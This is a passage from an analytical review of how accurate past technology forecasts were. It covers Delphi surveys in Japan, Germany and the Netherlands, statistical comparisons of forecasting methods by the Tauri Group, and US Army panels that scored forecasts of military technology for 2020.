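The Japanese audits also provide an indirect check on Germany's first large Delphi survey, which the German research ministry published in August 1993 using the same topics as Japan's 1992 survey. Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, writing for NISTEP, report that the two countries' experts forecast similar years. If only 10% of the topics had fully come about by 2009, the German dates can't have been much more accurate than the Japanese ones.

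The match is imperfect because a technology may be in use in one country and not in the other. The Japanese panels counted organ transplants as a failure partly because Japan had fallen behind Europe and America, and German judges might have judged the topic differently. But this would affect a minority of topics, since most describe a technical achievement that would count in any country.

The officials who compared the surveys in 1994 were encouraged by the agreement. In a foreword to the report by Kuwahara and colleagues, NISTEP's director-general took it as a sign that science and technology had become very global. That may be true, but it would also mean that the two groups of experts did not make their forecasts independently. Experts who read the same journals and attend the same conferences can easily make the same mistake. A second country's survey is therefore much less useful for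 checking whether a date is right than for finding views particular to one country.

### The Dutch survey of 1977

In 1977 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, a think tank that advises the Dutch government, published *The next twenty-five years*. The report was broader than a Delphi survey and built on background studies of subjects including energy, traffic, crime and leisure. *The future revisited* (van der Duin, Hazeu and colleagues, 2005) compared those studies with what had happened. Hazeu worked at the council, so this was only partly an outside check. The evaluation gives no overall hit rate because many of the studies explored possible futures without clearly predicting one.

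The council had asked its authors to assume a future without surprises. It then added a second version. In variant A economic growth continued, and in variant B it slowed to zero by the end of the period. The two variants were supposed to mark the limits of what was plausible, so a reader can check whether the outcome fell between them.

The survey did fairly well on the economy and transport. Economic growth ended up closer to variant A, and total mobility in 2000 was about midway between the two variants. The survey was less accurate on the details. Variant A overestimated car use and underestimated public transport, while variant B put car ownership in 2000 at its 1972 level.

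The survey's oil price forecast was far too high. Van der Duin and colleagues think its authors were too impressed by OPEC's power during the oil crisis and overlooked that high prices would probably lead people to find new sources of energy and use less of it. Zero growth was also an idea of the 1970s, when it worried or attracted many people following the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, but it did not describe the Netherlands of 2000.

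One wrong input could also distort several forecasts. The survey underestimated the population in 2000 by about 10%, which affected its figures for mobility, energy and the environment. In variant B, this worsened an underestimate of mobility, while in variant A it partly offset an overestimate of how much each person would travel. A scorer who checked only total mobility would therefore give variant A too much credit. Delphi audits can't reveal such errors because they assess each topic separately.

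The evaluators also checked the choice of subjects, which few scorers do. The council deserves credit for including climate change in 1977, but it had no separate studies of technology, migration or security, and its health study covered the size of the future population but not its ageing. Ageing was easier to foresee than the oil price, so leaving it out was arguably the worse mistake.

Van der Duin, Hazeu and colleagues recommend shorter horizons of 10 to 20 years for many subjects, depending on how fast the field changes. Twenty-five years may suit energy but is too long for communications. They also recommend including more people from outside the mainstream and making more use of scenarios. They concede that scenarios may not describe the future any better. Like the British, the council had changed its method long before anyone could know how accurate the old one had been, switching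 to scenarios in its next surveys, in 1980 and 1983.

### Whether a second round helps

The second round of a Delphi survey is supposed to correct errors and bring opinions together, but people who are unsure of a date may just move towards the group's answer. Kuwahara and colleagues call the average an "anchor" and note that disagreeing with the group can be uncomfortable even on paper. Convergence could therefore come from learning or from conformity, and the answers would look the same in either case.

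For its tenth survey, NISTEP analysed experts' opinions before they converged, then tested how repeating the questions changed the answers. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repetition changed the median year for about 20% of topics, mostly to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics. The biggest changes were in topics with distant dates and topics about a technology's use in society.

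*Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) analysed five older national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia. By contrast, the answers in most cases varied more in the second round than in the first. Respondents also tended to rate topics as more important in the second round, and HSE University's *Delphi Paradox* reports that they gave longer timeframes too.

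These results conflict less than they seem to. Sokolov and colleagues used the variance, which is very sensitive to a few extreme answers. If most experts moved closer together while a handful moved further away, the variance could rise even though the typical range narrowed. The groups also change between rounds. In Japan's 2001 survey, 272 people answered the first questionnaire on transport and 232 answered the second, so some of the difference may reflect who dropped out.

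Both studies agree that forecast dates tend to move later in the second round. This should make them more accurate, since so many forecasts have been too early, but a shift of two or three years in a fifth of the topics is small compared with the errors. The forecast date for the cancer metastasis topic moved 39 years later over five surveys, each with two rounds.

The transport study is the only one of the three to compare the rounds with what happened, and it found slightly lower accuracy in the second. Olesia Maibakh, one of its authors, argues that this casts doubt on the idea that repetition automatically improves estimates. However, accuracy fell by only three percentage points, or roughly ten observations if the 647 are divided about equally between the rounds. If the rounds were separate random samples, each with half the observations, chance alone would produce a gap at least this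 large more than a third of the time. But the rounds cover the same topics, so a proper test would count the forecasts that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show that a second round does harm, but it gives organisers reason to doubt that the extra work improves accuracy, at least in transport. Yokoo and Koshiba still consider repetition useful for emerging topics with many uncertainties, though they want fewer questions and an easier procedure.

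Maibakh would replace the classic second round with meetings where experts discuss why their estimates differ. GO-Science did something similar in its survey of technological needs, returning the scores to the experts in workshops and later clarifying discrepancies. Meetings would restore some of the social pressure that the Delphi method was designed to remove, but they would also reveal the experts' reasons, which a median year doesn't show. An expert who gives a date twenty years later than everyone else may know about an obstacle the others have missed.

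### Who should answer

Japan's surveys have included people with limited knowledge of a topic as well as specialists. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) concluded that the 1992 survey would be more reliable if only experts answered. Most of its forecasts were for 2001 or later, so the 1997 study must have measured reliability by something other than whether the experts' dates were right.

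Specialists may give more consistent answers because they understand the question, but those answers may still be consistently too early because specialists believe in their work or need funding for it. Averaging the answers of more such specialists would make the forecast more stable but no more accurate. This makes specialists' consistency easier to reconcile with the advice of Kuwahara and colleagues to include informed people from outside the field.

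The 1992 dates have now passed, so if the original answers survive with each respondent's level of expertise, a researcher could compare how far the specialists' and the other respondents' forecasts were from the actual dates. Ideally, the researcher would separately analyse topics where the specialists stood to gain funding. The results would be more useful to the next survey's organisers than another overall realization rate, because organisers can choose whom to ask.

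## Statistical comparisons of forecasting methods

Ministries can forecast technology by surveying experts, extending trends, building models or writing scenarios. To find out which method works best, the Tauri Group, an American consultancy working for the US Defense Department, searched hundreds of publications for forecasts that specified a date and checked which had come true. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate, especially about timing. Their advantage over expert judgement is less certain than it looks, because almost all the expert forecasts in the latest study came from a single survey published in 1964.

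### Two thousand forecasts, half of them checked

The Defense Department's research office wanted to measure the accuracy of existing forecasting methods as a baseline for new tools. The Tauri Group, later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, conducted the first study in 2011, which became the 2013 article by Fye et al. It used 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy, a trade website. Carie Mullins, a co-author of the article, extended the work in August 2012. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by universities, companies, governments and other public sources. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and could verify 1,055.

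The 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, also by Mullins, was smaller, and many of its 435 verified forecasts were about population, the economy or the environment rather than technology.

The analysts coded each forecast by attributes that might affect its accuracy. The first study used nine, including method, time horizon, field and type of publication. The analysts normally wanted two independent sources to verify a forecast, and a senior analyst then reviewed the verdict. About 15% of the forecasts in the 2018 study had only one source, often because a single body, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, had the only good figures.

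Analysts used fixed rules to score loosely worded forecasts. They took "soon" to mean one to five years and "several" to mean four to ten, and they required a "significant" increase to exceed 15%. They counted "likely" as a forecast that the event would happen and dropped statements containing "may" or "could". These rules make the scoring consistent, but an author who wrote "soon" in 1967 may have meant a different length of time.

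The timing window was 30% of the forecast horizon either way, as described above, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was correct if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

### Trends against experts

Fye et al. found that only two of the nine attributes they tested, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Expert forecasts most often described events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted timing more accurately.

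That division of labour is plausible because experts know which problems researchers are likely to solve, but the date also depends on money, regulation and demand. It also fits Japan's Delphi record, in which most topics were at least partly realised but few were complete by their forecast dates.

The 2018 figures support only half of that claim. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. It also leaves out twelve forecasts that Mullins excluded because their dates were more than 23 years out.

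| Method | Forecasts | Correct within the timing window | Happened at any time | Average error of those that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Numerical trends and models again had the smallest timing errors. But the experts, who had been the best at predicting whether something would happen, were now the worst at that too.

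The sources of the forecasts explain much of this reversal. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a survey that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. About a quarter of the expert forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. The survey was also unusually hard to interpret. Its experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the analysts suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant. A ministry can therefore infer very little from this survey's low score about how accurate a well-worded survey would be today.

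The forecasts made with the other methods also came from only a few documents. One NASA report supplied all the qualitative trends. Most of the numerical trends came from a second NASA report (68% correct) and a UN study of urban and rural population (43% correct). An FAO study of agriculture also used numerical trends, and only two of its ten forecasts were correct. The gap in accuracy between the second NASA report and the FAO study is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table, although ten forecasts is a small sample.

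Mullins calculated that if trends and experts were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. The calculation treats every forecast as independent, but sixty forecasts from one survey share the same experts, wording and view of the world in 1964. The evidence is therefore closer to a comparison of three documents with one. The advantage of trends over experts is still believable because the first study found it in a different and more varied sample, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

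The effect of a forecast's method is also hard to separate from the effect of its subject. Economic forecasts were the least accurate, with 18% correct, and just over half of them came from scenarios. Scenarios may be a poor way to forecast, or economics may be the hardest subject to forecast. Mullins says that a larger sample of economic forecasts is needed to tell which explanation is right.

Government authorship seems to make little difference to accuracy. The first study found similar success rates for government documents and other sources. In the 2018 data, 36% of the forecasts in government reports were correct (113 of 310), compared with 32% of those in other documents (39 of 121). The government category included UN and OECD reports.

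### Should experts adjust the trend?

Few agencies would publish a trend line without consulting specialists. The officials interviewed by Sylak-Glassman and colleagues distrusted automated forecasting tools and expected analysts to interpret any output before it reached a decision-maker, though some still wanted help extrapolating trends.

The evidence on combining quantitative methods with expert judgement is mixed. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which experts made quantitative forecasts less accurate by revising them. But combined methods generally do better, according to a 2024 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, cited by New Space Economy. Both could be right, because an expert can help choose which trend to extend without changing the result. The 2018 data can't settle the question, because although forecasts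 made with several methods scored seven out of seven, all seven came from one report on farming.

### Why thirty-year forecasts looked as good as ten-year ones

In 2018, Mullins found no significant effect of forecast horizon, which seems to contradict the first study. The results differ partly because the 2018 sample had no forecasts of less than ten years, so Mullins could not compare short horizons with long ones, and partly because the timing rule becomes more lenient as the horizon grows.

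Mullins calculated how often a random guess would be right and assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. That period is the longest horizon in the data (36 years) plus the largest timing error allowed (23 years). For a horizon of *t* years, the window of acceptable years is 1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t* years wide, so a guess is more likely to be right at longer horizons. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, which gives a guess a 7 in 59 chance, or 12%, of being right. A thirty-year forecast has a 19-year window, which gives a 32% chance. The average chance over all horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21%.

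Mullins compared every method with that average. Comparing each group of horizons with its own chance level gives different results. The middle column is based on the assumption that horizons were spread evenly within each group.

| Horizon | Random guess | Actual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12% | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 17% | 33% |
| Over 20 years | 31% | 36% |

Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while forecasts of more than twenty years barely beat it. On this reading, the 2018 data are consistent with the first study's finding that accuracy declines over longer horizons, but the wider window hides the decline.

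The 21% baseline also undermines one of the study's headline findings, that every method beats an uninformed guess. Expert judgement scored 17%, below the baseline. Mullins tested whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, found that none was, and concluded that all were better. But a method that isn't significantly worse than guessing may still be no better. With only 58 forecasts, the experts' true success rate could easily be above or below 21%. The 2012 extension reached a more cautious result, that six of eight methods were significantly better than chance.

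### Forecasts that never came true

Both the 2013 article and the 2018 report conclude that forecasters are as likely to give dates that are too late as too early. This seems to conflict with Britain's Delphi survey, where the experts' dates were consistently too early.

The conflict mostly disappears when we consider which forecasts the calculation included. An error in years can be calculated only if the event has happened and can be dated, which in 2018 was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts. Many of the other 187 described something that had still not happened. For a technology, that is the most optimistic error possible, but the average leaves these forecasts out. For some others, such as forecasts that an existing situation would continue, the analysts did not look for a date. But if even half of the 187 count as too optimistic, the forecast dates were clearly more often too early than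 too late.

### A list from 1967, and why computing did better

The best-known earlier benchmark is the list of 100 innovations expected by 2000 in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely.

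Accuracy varied widely by field. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including health, transport and defence. Albright suggests that steady trends such as Moore's law may have made computing more predictable. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

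A less flattering explanation is that when a field improves very quickly, almost any forecast that some new capability will arrive within 33 years comes true, even if the forecaster has no special insight. Forecasting the size of the change is harder. In 1991 Japan's Economic Planning Agency predicted that, if there was a breakthrough, the market for personal mobile communications would be about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010. The market had reached about $10 billion by 1999 and passed $20 billion by 2005, but the forecast would still count as fully correct if judged only on whether mobile phones would spread.

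Mullins also scored *The Year 2000* and found 12 of 32 forecasts correct. This result is not directly comparable with Albright's because some of the 32 forecasts were about population and the labour force.

Futurists who grade their own forecasts report higher scores. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues scored about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Outsiders can be much harsher, as when the blogger Dan Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. These people made different forecasts, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to the judges alone. Still, forecasters' scores for their own work deserve less trust than those from a panel like Albright's.

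### Horizon scanning put to the public

Horizon scanning rarely produces dated forecasts, so the Tauri Group's method can't score most of it. In *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* (2020), Washida and Yahata instead asked 262 Japanese adults in May 2019 whether each of 20 descriptions of future society had become reality.

| Origin of the scenarios | Method | Number | Average share of respondents who called them accurate |
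|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2006 | Horizon scanning | 8 | 40.3% |
| Business students, 2012 | Horizon scanning | 6 | 42.7% |
| NEDO, a Japanese government technology agency, 2007 | Technology roadmap | 3 | 24.9% |
| Deloitte, a consultancy, 2014 | Conventional forecasting | 3 | 30.8% |

Washida and Yahata conclude that horizon scanning has significantly higher predictive value. A figure of 40% means that, on average, four in ten respondents agreed at least somewhat that a scenario was accurate, not that 40% of the scenarios came true. Ordinary people can reasonably judge whether their own lives have changed, and are better placed to do so than Japan's expert panels, but they are less able to judge a long paragraph that mixes several claims. One of the 2006 scenarios forecast a wider income gap, a split between the values of old and young, and a divide over what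 counts as a good life, and respondents gave all three a single rating.

The comparison was also uneven. The 2006 scenarios described Japan in 2019, the year of the survey, while NEDO's described the country around 2025 and Deloitte's described global health care in 2020. Washida and Yahata excluded four of NEDO's five pamphlets as too futuristic. From the fifth, they dropped one scenario because it had already come true by 2007, and another because only Toyota had built the hydrogen cars it described. One of the remaining three predicted that Japan's big cities would be lined with robot-built towers over 1,000 metres high. That forecast would still fail if tested today, but the test included only six conventional scenarios, so a few different choices could have changed the result.

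Washida was also the lead author of the work that presented the 2006 scenarios, and the student scenarios came from his university. Nothing suggests that he deliberately chose which scenarios would win, but a test by someone with no stake in the method, using scenarios with the same target year and subject, would be far more convincing.

The article's own example of successful scanning shows the danger of judging forecasts after the fact. In 2014, one of its two authors collected reports about infected mosquitoes, syphilis, prostitution and drugs in the EU, and tuberculosis in Japanese slums. He inferred a risk of a widespread epidemic, which the article treats as foreseeing COVID-19. None of the reports concerned a new respiratory virus. Epidemics are frequent enough that a warning without a disease or a date was almost bound to look right eventually.

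### Can long-range track records be assessed at all?

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises and finds the random-guess baselines in both Tauri studies unconvincing.

Some of his objections concern the forecasts themselves, which were often too vague to judge and rarely included how confident the forecaster was. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance but a bad one if they gave each 90%. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts later, so forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy rather than, say, attention.

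Practising futurists partly confirm this last point. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) explains that clients act on a forecast, or fail to, at about the time they receive it, so whether it later proves right hardly matters to them. Many forecasts belong to the client and never become public. Pooled samples therefore miss them, and nobody knows whether they are better or worse than published forecasts.

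A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objects that the question is too general, because some long-range forecasts are trivially easy and others hopeless. The commenter would instead start with the best forecasters and the easiest questions, and see how far ahead they can forecast. This is a sensible way to find out what is possible, but it wouldn't tell a government how far to trust its existing reports, in which ordinary committees answer hard questions.

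Muehlhauser's objections weaken comparisons between methods much more than they weaken simple counts of success. A count with a stated timing rule can still show a ministry whether the dates in old reports were reliable, and mostly they were not. In the 2018 sample, 152 of 435 forecasts (35%) fell within a fairly generous window. Kott and Perconti's panel gave military forecasts a much higher average of 0.76, but it used a different rule and rated statements chosen for their technical detail.

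Forecasters choose both their questions and their methods. They extend trends where they have decades of data, as with population, and consult experts where they have none. Because the questions suited to trends are easier, trend forecasts would score higher even if both methods were equally good, so a higher score doesn't show that the method caused better forecasts.

Excluding vague forecasts distorts the comparison further. Most of the statements in NASA's 1976 forecast of space technology were left out of the data because they were unspecific, were hedged with words like "may", or appeared only in charts of what was possible. *Global Trends 2015*, a report by the US National Intelligence Council, contributed one forecast whose outcome was verified, and it did not come true. Methods that produce numbers lose fewer statements this way, so the remaining expert forecasts may be unrepresentative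 of what the experts said.

A fairer baseline would be specific to each question, but old reports rarely have one. *Predictions*, in which the annual State of AI Report grades its own one-year forecasts, rejects the coin flip as a benchmark. Most of its forecasts are of unusual events, so a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well.

Hindcasting avoids several of these problems. Researchers take a technology's historical data, hide everything after a chosen year, use each method to forecast the hidden part and compare the errors, so every method is tested on the same questions. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) applied this to a database of technologies and found that forecasts based on a technology's production volume were more accurate than those based on the passage of time. The result held for randomly chosen subsets of the data. A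 forecaster using the production method must still predict future production. Hindcasting also only works for technologies that already have a record of costs or performance.

Testing forecasting methods on past data can't measure expert judgement, since today's experts know what happened. To test it, an agency would have to give experts and trend forecasters the same questions and wait ten years or more. Japan could do this at little extra cost in its five-yearly survey by adding a trend forecast to every topic that names a measurable quantity, such as the efficiency of a solar cell.

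## Military technology forecasts for 2020, judged by a panel

In Kott and Perconti's study, ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, all taken from publications of the 1990s. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, and few studies of long-range forecasts report one as high. Ten years earlier, other army scientists had given a C to a forecast the army had commissioned, and found only about a quarter of its topics about right. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted, since the earlier reviewers marked the forecast down for slow progress and for technologies it had missed.

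### Five sources, only one of them official

Kott and Perconti looked for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described the warfare of 2020. They wanted several forecasters so that one unusually gifted author couldn't skew the result, and they chose five sources.

| Source | Kind of publication | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Michael O'Hanlon, 2000 | Book by a defence analyst | 33 |
| Richard Newman, 1996 | News magazine article | 20 |
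| Michael Vickers, 1996 | Think-tank report | 16 |
| Army After Next, 1995–97 | Project by army officers | 14 |
| Ralph Peters, 1991 | Novel | 12 |

The numbers add up to more than 81 because some statements appeared in several sources. Army After Next was the only official exercise, so the result is better evidence about well-informed defence writers than about government foresight. Even the novelist was an army intelligence officer at the time. Kott and Perconti call some of his technologies uncannily accurate. Selection is a small concern here, because a 1991 novel is more likely to turn up in a search decades later if people remember it as prophetic.

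They admired one 1992 study but left it out because it gave no target year. They also kept to ground warfare, the field they and the judges knew best, and dropped technologies too secret to check in public sources.

### How the panel judged

Other studies measure how widely people have adopted a technology or how much it has changed an industry. Kott and Perconti rejected both measures because they depend partly on whether there is a war. They counted a system once it had reached readiness level 8, was on sale or was in experimental use.

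That is a sensible criterion for research managers but less useful to equipment buyers, because a weapon can pass all its tests and still cost too much to field.

The judges were civilian army employees with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each worked alone and could skip statements outside their field. They gave 637 ratings, nearly eight per statement. Kott and Perconti allowed partial credit because a technology can change direction over thirty years. For instance, it may do only one of two predicted jobs because the military no longer wants the other.

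Partial credit made little difference. Only ten statements received a final mark other than 0 or 1, and seven of those received exactly 0.5. Between 56 and 59 statements, or about 70%, must therefore have received full marks. In Japan's audits, by contrast, most successes were partial.

The timing rule raised the score more. A technology that was forecast in 1996 for 2020 earned full marks even if it arrived in 1998. This is a fair reading of "by 2020", but it partly explains why the score is so far above the 14% that Fye et al. found for forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead, where an early arrival could count as a miss.

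### A hit, a miss and a disagreement

Kott and Perconti list all 81 statements but publish individual ratings for only three, so readers have to check most outcomes elsewhere.

The forecast "A mortar round will be precision guided," from O'Hanlon's own book, came true. O'Hanlon (2018) reports in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* that mortar rounds can now use GPS to steer themselves to a target.

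In the novel, an aerial gunship uses an electromagnetic gun, which fires projectiles with electric power instead of an explosive charge. Nobody has put one on a gunship, and in 2018 O'Hanlon still expected such guns to be an emerging technology in 2020. The list also includes O'Hanlon's opposite forecast, that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms. The two forecasts could not both be right, nor could a similar pair about lasers. The average of 0.76 therefore describes the whole group of sources, and any one of them may have done much better or worse.

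The judges disagreed about the statement that "a tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned". Six gave it the full mark of 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. They may have read it differently, since a remote-controlled gun is much easier to build than a tank that fights by itself. Kott and Perconti admit that the judges had to guess what some forecasters meant. Because they usually adopted the prevailing view, the final mark was probably 1, although the ratings average 0.84.

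### Sensors and networks against guns and vehicles

Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects.

| Category | Statements | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
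| Weapons for targets in direct view | 9 | 0.50 |

The 38 statements in the first three categories, which cover information technology, averaged 0.87, and the 43 on physical technology averaged 0.65. To test the difference, Kott and Perconti counted a statement as valid if it earned at least half a mark. On that count, 36 of the information statements (95%) and 30 of the physical ones (70%) were valid. If both kinds of technology were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (chi-squared test, p = 0.0044). With a threshold of more than half a mark, the counts fell to 32 and 27, and p rose to 0.035.

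The test treats each statement as a separate piece of evidence, but many of them overlap. At least 14 of the 81 mention drones, and several of the command and control statements describe the same idea, that commanders and soldiers will share a live picture of the battlefield. When that idea proved right, those statements came true together. The evidence for the gap is therefore weaker than 0.0044 suggests. The gap is probably still real, because Albright's panel found the same pattern.

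A mistake about a vehicle also tends to cost more than a mistake about a sensor, but the average gives each statement equal weight. A group of forecasts can therefore be mostly right even if an army spends heavily on the basis of a wrong one. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) gives the example of the Future Combat System, an army plan for a networked family of lighter vehicles that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Kott thinks the army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was decades away.

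### How far the score can be trusted

The study's biggest gap is the lack of a baseline. All but five of the 81 statements predict that something will exist, and some of those things already existed when the forecasts were made. Patriot batteries had fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991, years before O'Hanlon's forecast that a system would provide theatre missile defence. Multispectral sensors had flown on satellites since the 1970s. The forecasters may have meant something more advanced, but the short statements the judges saw don't show it. A simple check would be to score separately the technologies that had no working prototype at the time of the forecast.

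Kott points out that the statements also describe features, not performance. A forecast that tank munitions will be laser-guided can come true whatever their range or the armour they can pierce. He argues that performance figures may be even easier to forecast, because a measure of the firepower of weapons from bows to tanks has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. But he fitted that trend to past data, and a good fit doesn't show that anyone could have used it to forecast 2020.

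With the caveats removed, a forecast lost a mark if the research failed and gained an undeserved one if it succeeded. Dropping the vague statements may even have lowered the average score, since a lenient judge would probably have accepted many of them.

The judges rated the statements by 2018, up to two years before the 2020 target date, and a few of the Army After Next forecasts were for 2025. Judging early could only lower the ratings of forecasts that something would arrive, though it would favor the five forecasts that something would not. The overall score might therefore be slightly higher once all the target dates have passed.

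All ten judges worked for the army, and Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at its research laboratory. People who have spent decades developing such technologies may be too ready to call them finished. Kott and Perconti chose the judges for their expertise and told them to use only public evidence, even where they had better private information. Judges from outside the army could repeat the exercise with the published list.

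### O'Hanlon's A-minus

O'Hanlon, the largest single source for the panel's list, has also assessed his own forecasts. In 2000 he sorted 29 technologies by how fast he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they couldn't previously attempt. In 2018 he graded the technologies' actual progress.

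| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Same grade in 2018 | Changed grade in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 fell to moderate, 1 rose to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 rose to high |
| **Total** | **29** | **19** | **10** |

O'Hanlon gives his forecasts an A-minus, although only 66% of his original grades matched the ones he gave in 2018, and every forecast of "high" was wrong. Forecasting "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of the 2018 grades, or 83%, but would have missed the revolution in computing, which O'Hanlon predicted correctly. He was also right in his main argument that rapid change would come in only a few areas of military technology, when many American defence thinkers in the 1990s expected it in most.

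He attributes this success to how long large weapons take to develop. Many of the platforms of 2020, such as the F-35 fighter, were already in research or prototype form in 2000, so he doubts that "predictions" is the right word for what he said about them.

Some of his grades look generous to the original forecast. He reports that infrared detectors have up to 100 times as many pixels as they did twenty years earlier, yet he keeps that category at "moderate". He concedes that it is debatable whether the change was revolutionary.

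The panel's rule strongly affects how the laser forecast is judged, because it counts even experimental use as availability. O'Hanlon had expected moderate progress and judges that he was right. Kott and Perconti restated his forecast as a claim that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. O'Hanlon himself reports that smaller lasers have been deployed on ground vehicles, which would make that claim false under the panel's rule.

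The table omits his worst miss, which was failing to foresee how vulnerable computers would make modern weapons to cyberattack. He calls this perhaps the most consequential development of the period, but it was not one of his 29 categories, so it does not count against him. Two other forecasters, Vickers and Peters, foresaw part of the threat, predicting computer viruses that could destroy an enemy's network. He also underestimated robotics, because he had studied technologies one at a time and the advance came from combining them. The wars after 2001 then gave the armed forces a strong reason to use drones.

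### A C for the army's own forecast

The closest official comparison is STAR21, a large study of future technologies that the National Research Council completed for the army in 1992. Its main technology forecasts looked about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), which the army's chief scientist requested, Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked senior army scientists how those forecasts had turned out.

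The reviewers sorted 104 topics into five groups. Roughly a quarter were about right, a quarter had progressed more slowly than forecast, a quarter were wrong, and a quarter were developments that STAR21 had missed. A handful, such as computer memory, had progressed faster than forecast. The overall grade was a C, which is slightly harsh because the grades for the 19 sections average between a B and a C.

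Two adjustments make these figures more comparable with Kott and Perconti's. Without the missed topics, about a third of the forecasts were right. Also counting those that were only too fast or too slow as successes raises the share to about two thirds, not far below 0.76. This count is too generous to STAR21 in some cases, since its overestimated topics include the electromagnetic gun, which the reviewers still thought was about 20 years away. But the comparison shows that two groups of army scientists could reach very different headline results without disagreeing much about the technology. It also suggests that working for the army does not by itself make a judge lenient.

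The missed topics complicate the finding that information technology is easier to forecast. Lyons and colleagues report that STAR21's most serious omissions were in computers and communications, including the World Wide Web, search engines and the spread of wireless devices. Kott and Perconti's count does not include such omissions. Forecasters may be good at predicting which information technologies will arrive and still miss the most important ones. The reviewers were sometimes too strict about omissions because they mostly read the summary volume, while STAR21 discussed very small drones and GPS in separate reports on military systems.

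### The NATO papers of 2025 and 2026

Kott and Perconti (2025) presented their result to a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* They put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition, and recommended using such forecasts to manage NATO's research. The figure matches the one from 2018, and their summary mentions no new forecasts and no evidence from the war in Ukraine, so it is safest to treat the two papers as one piece of evidence.

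A second scoring would be worthwhile because the war has brought years of fighting between large armies, with both sides constantly using drones. Judges could now assess which of the technologies that passed in 2018 also worked in battle, and how many soldiers had them.

In *Betting on blue*, another paper for the NATO Defense College, Connable (2026) argues that forecasts for buying weapons need solid evidence about how wars are fought, and that this evidence is inadequate for land warfare. He recommends studying many past battles through a new Ground Combat Database, and warns that without a broader understanding of land war, NATO may buy the wrong equipment even for the threat from Russia. His argument is compatible with the 76% figure, because an army can know which weapons will exist in twenty years and still choose badly among them.

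## The 2002 US report on converging technologies, scored claim by claim

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), was much more ambitious than the military forecasts, many of which described weapons that engineers were already developing. Its overview listed twenty changes that technology could bring about within two decades, from wearable computers to profitable mining on the Moon. By the end of 2022, three had happened, ten had happened partly or late, four had not happened, and three were too vague to score. The successes came mostly from computing, and much less from the merging of sciences that the report was named after.

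### A workshop and its essays

In May 2001 NSF staff began planning a workshop on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) might improve human abilities. The NSF and the Department of Commerce held it in Virginia that December. Speakers from government, industry and universities, including former Speaker of the House Newt Gingrich, gave about fifty presentations. Roco and Bainbridge published the contributions in June 2002 with their own overview, which contains the list.

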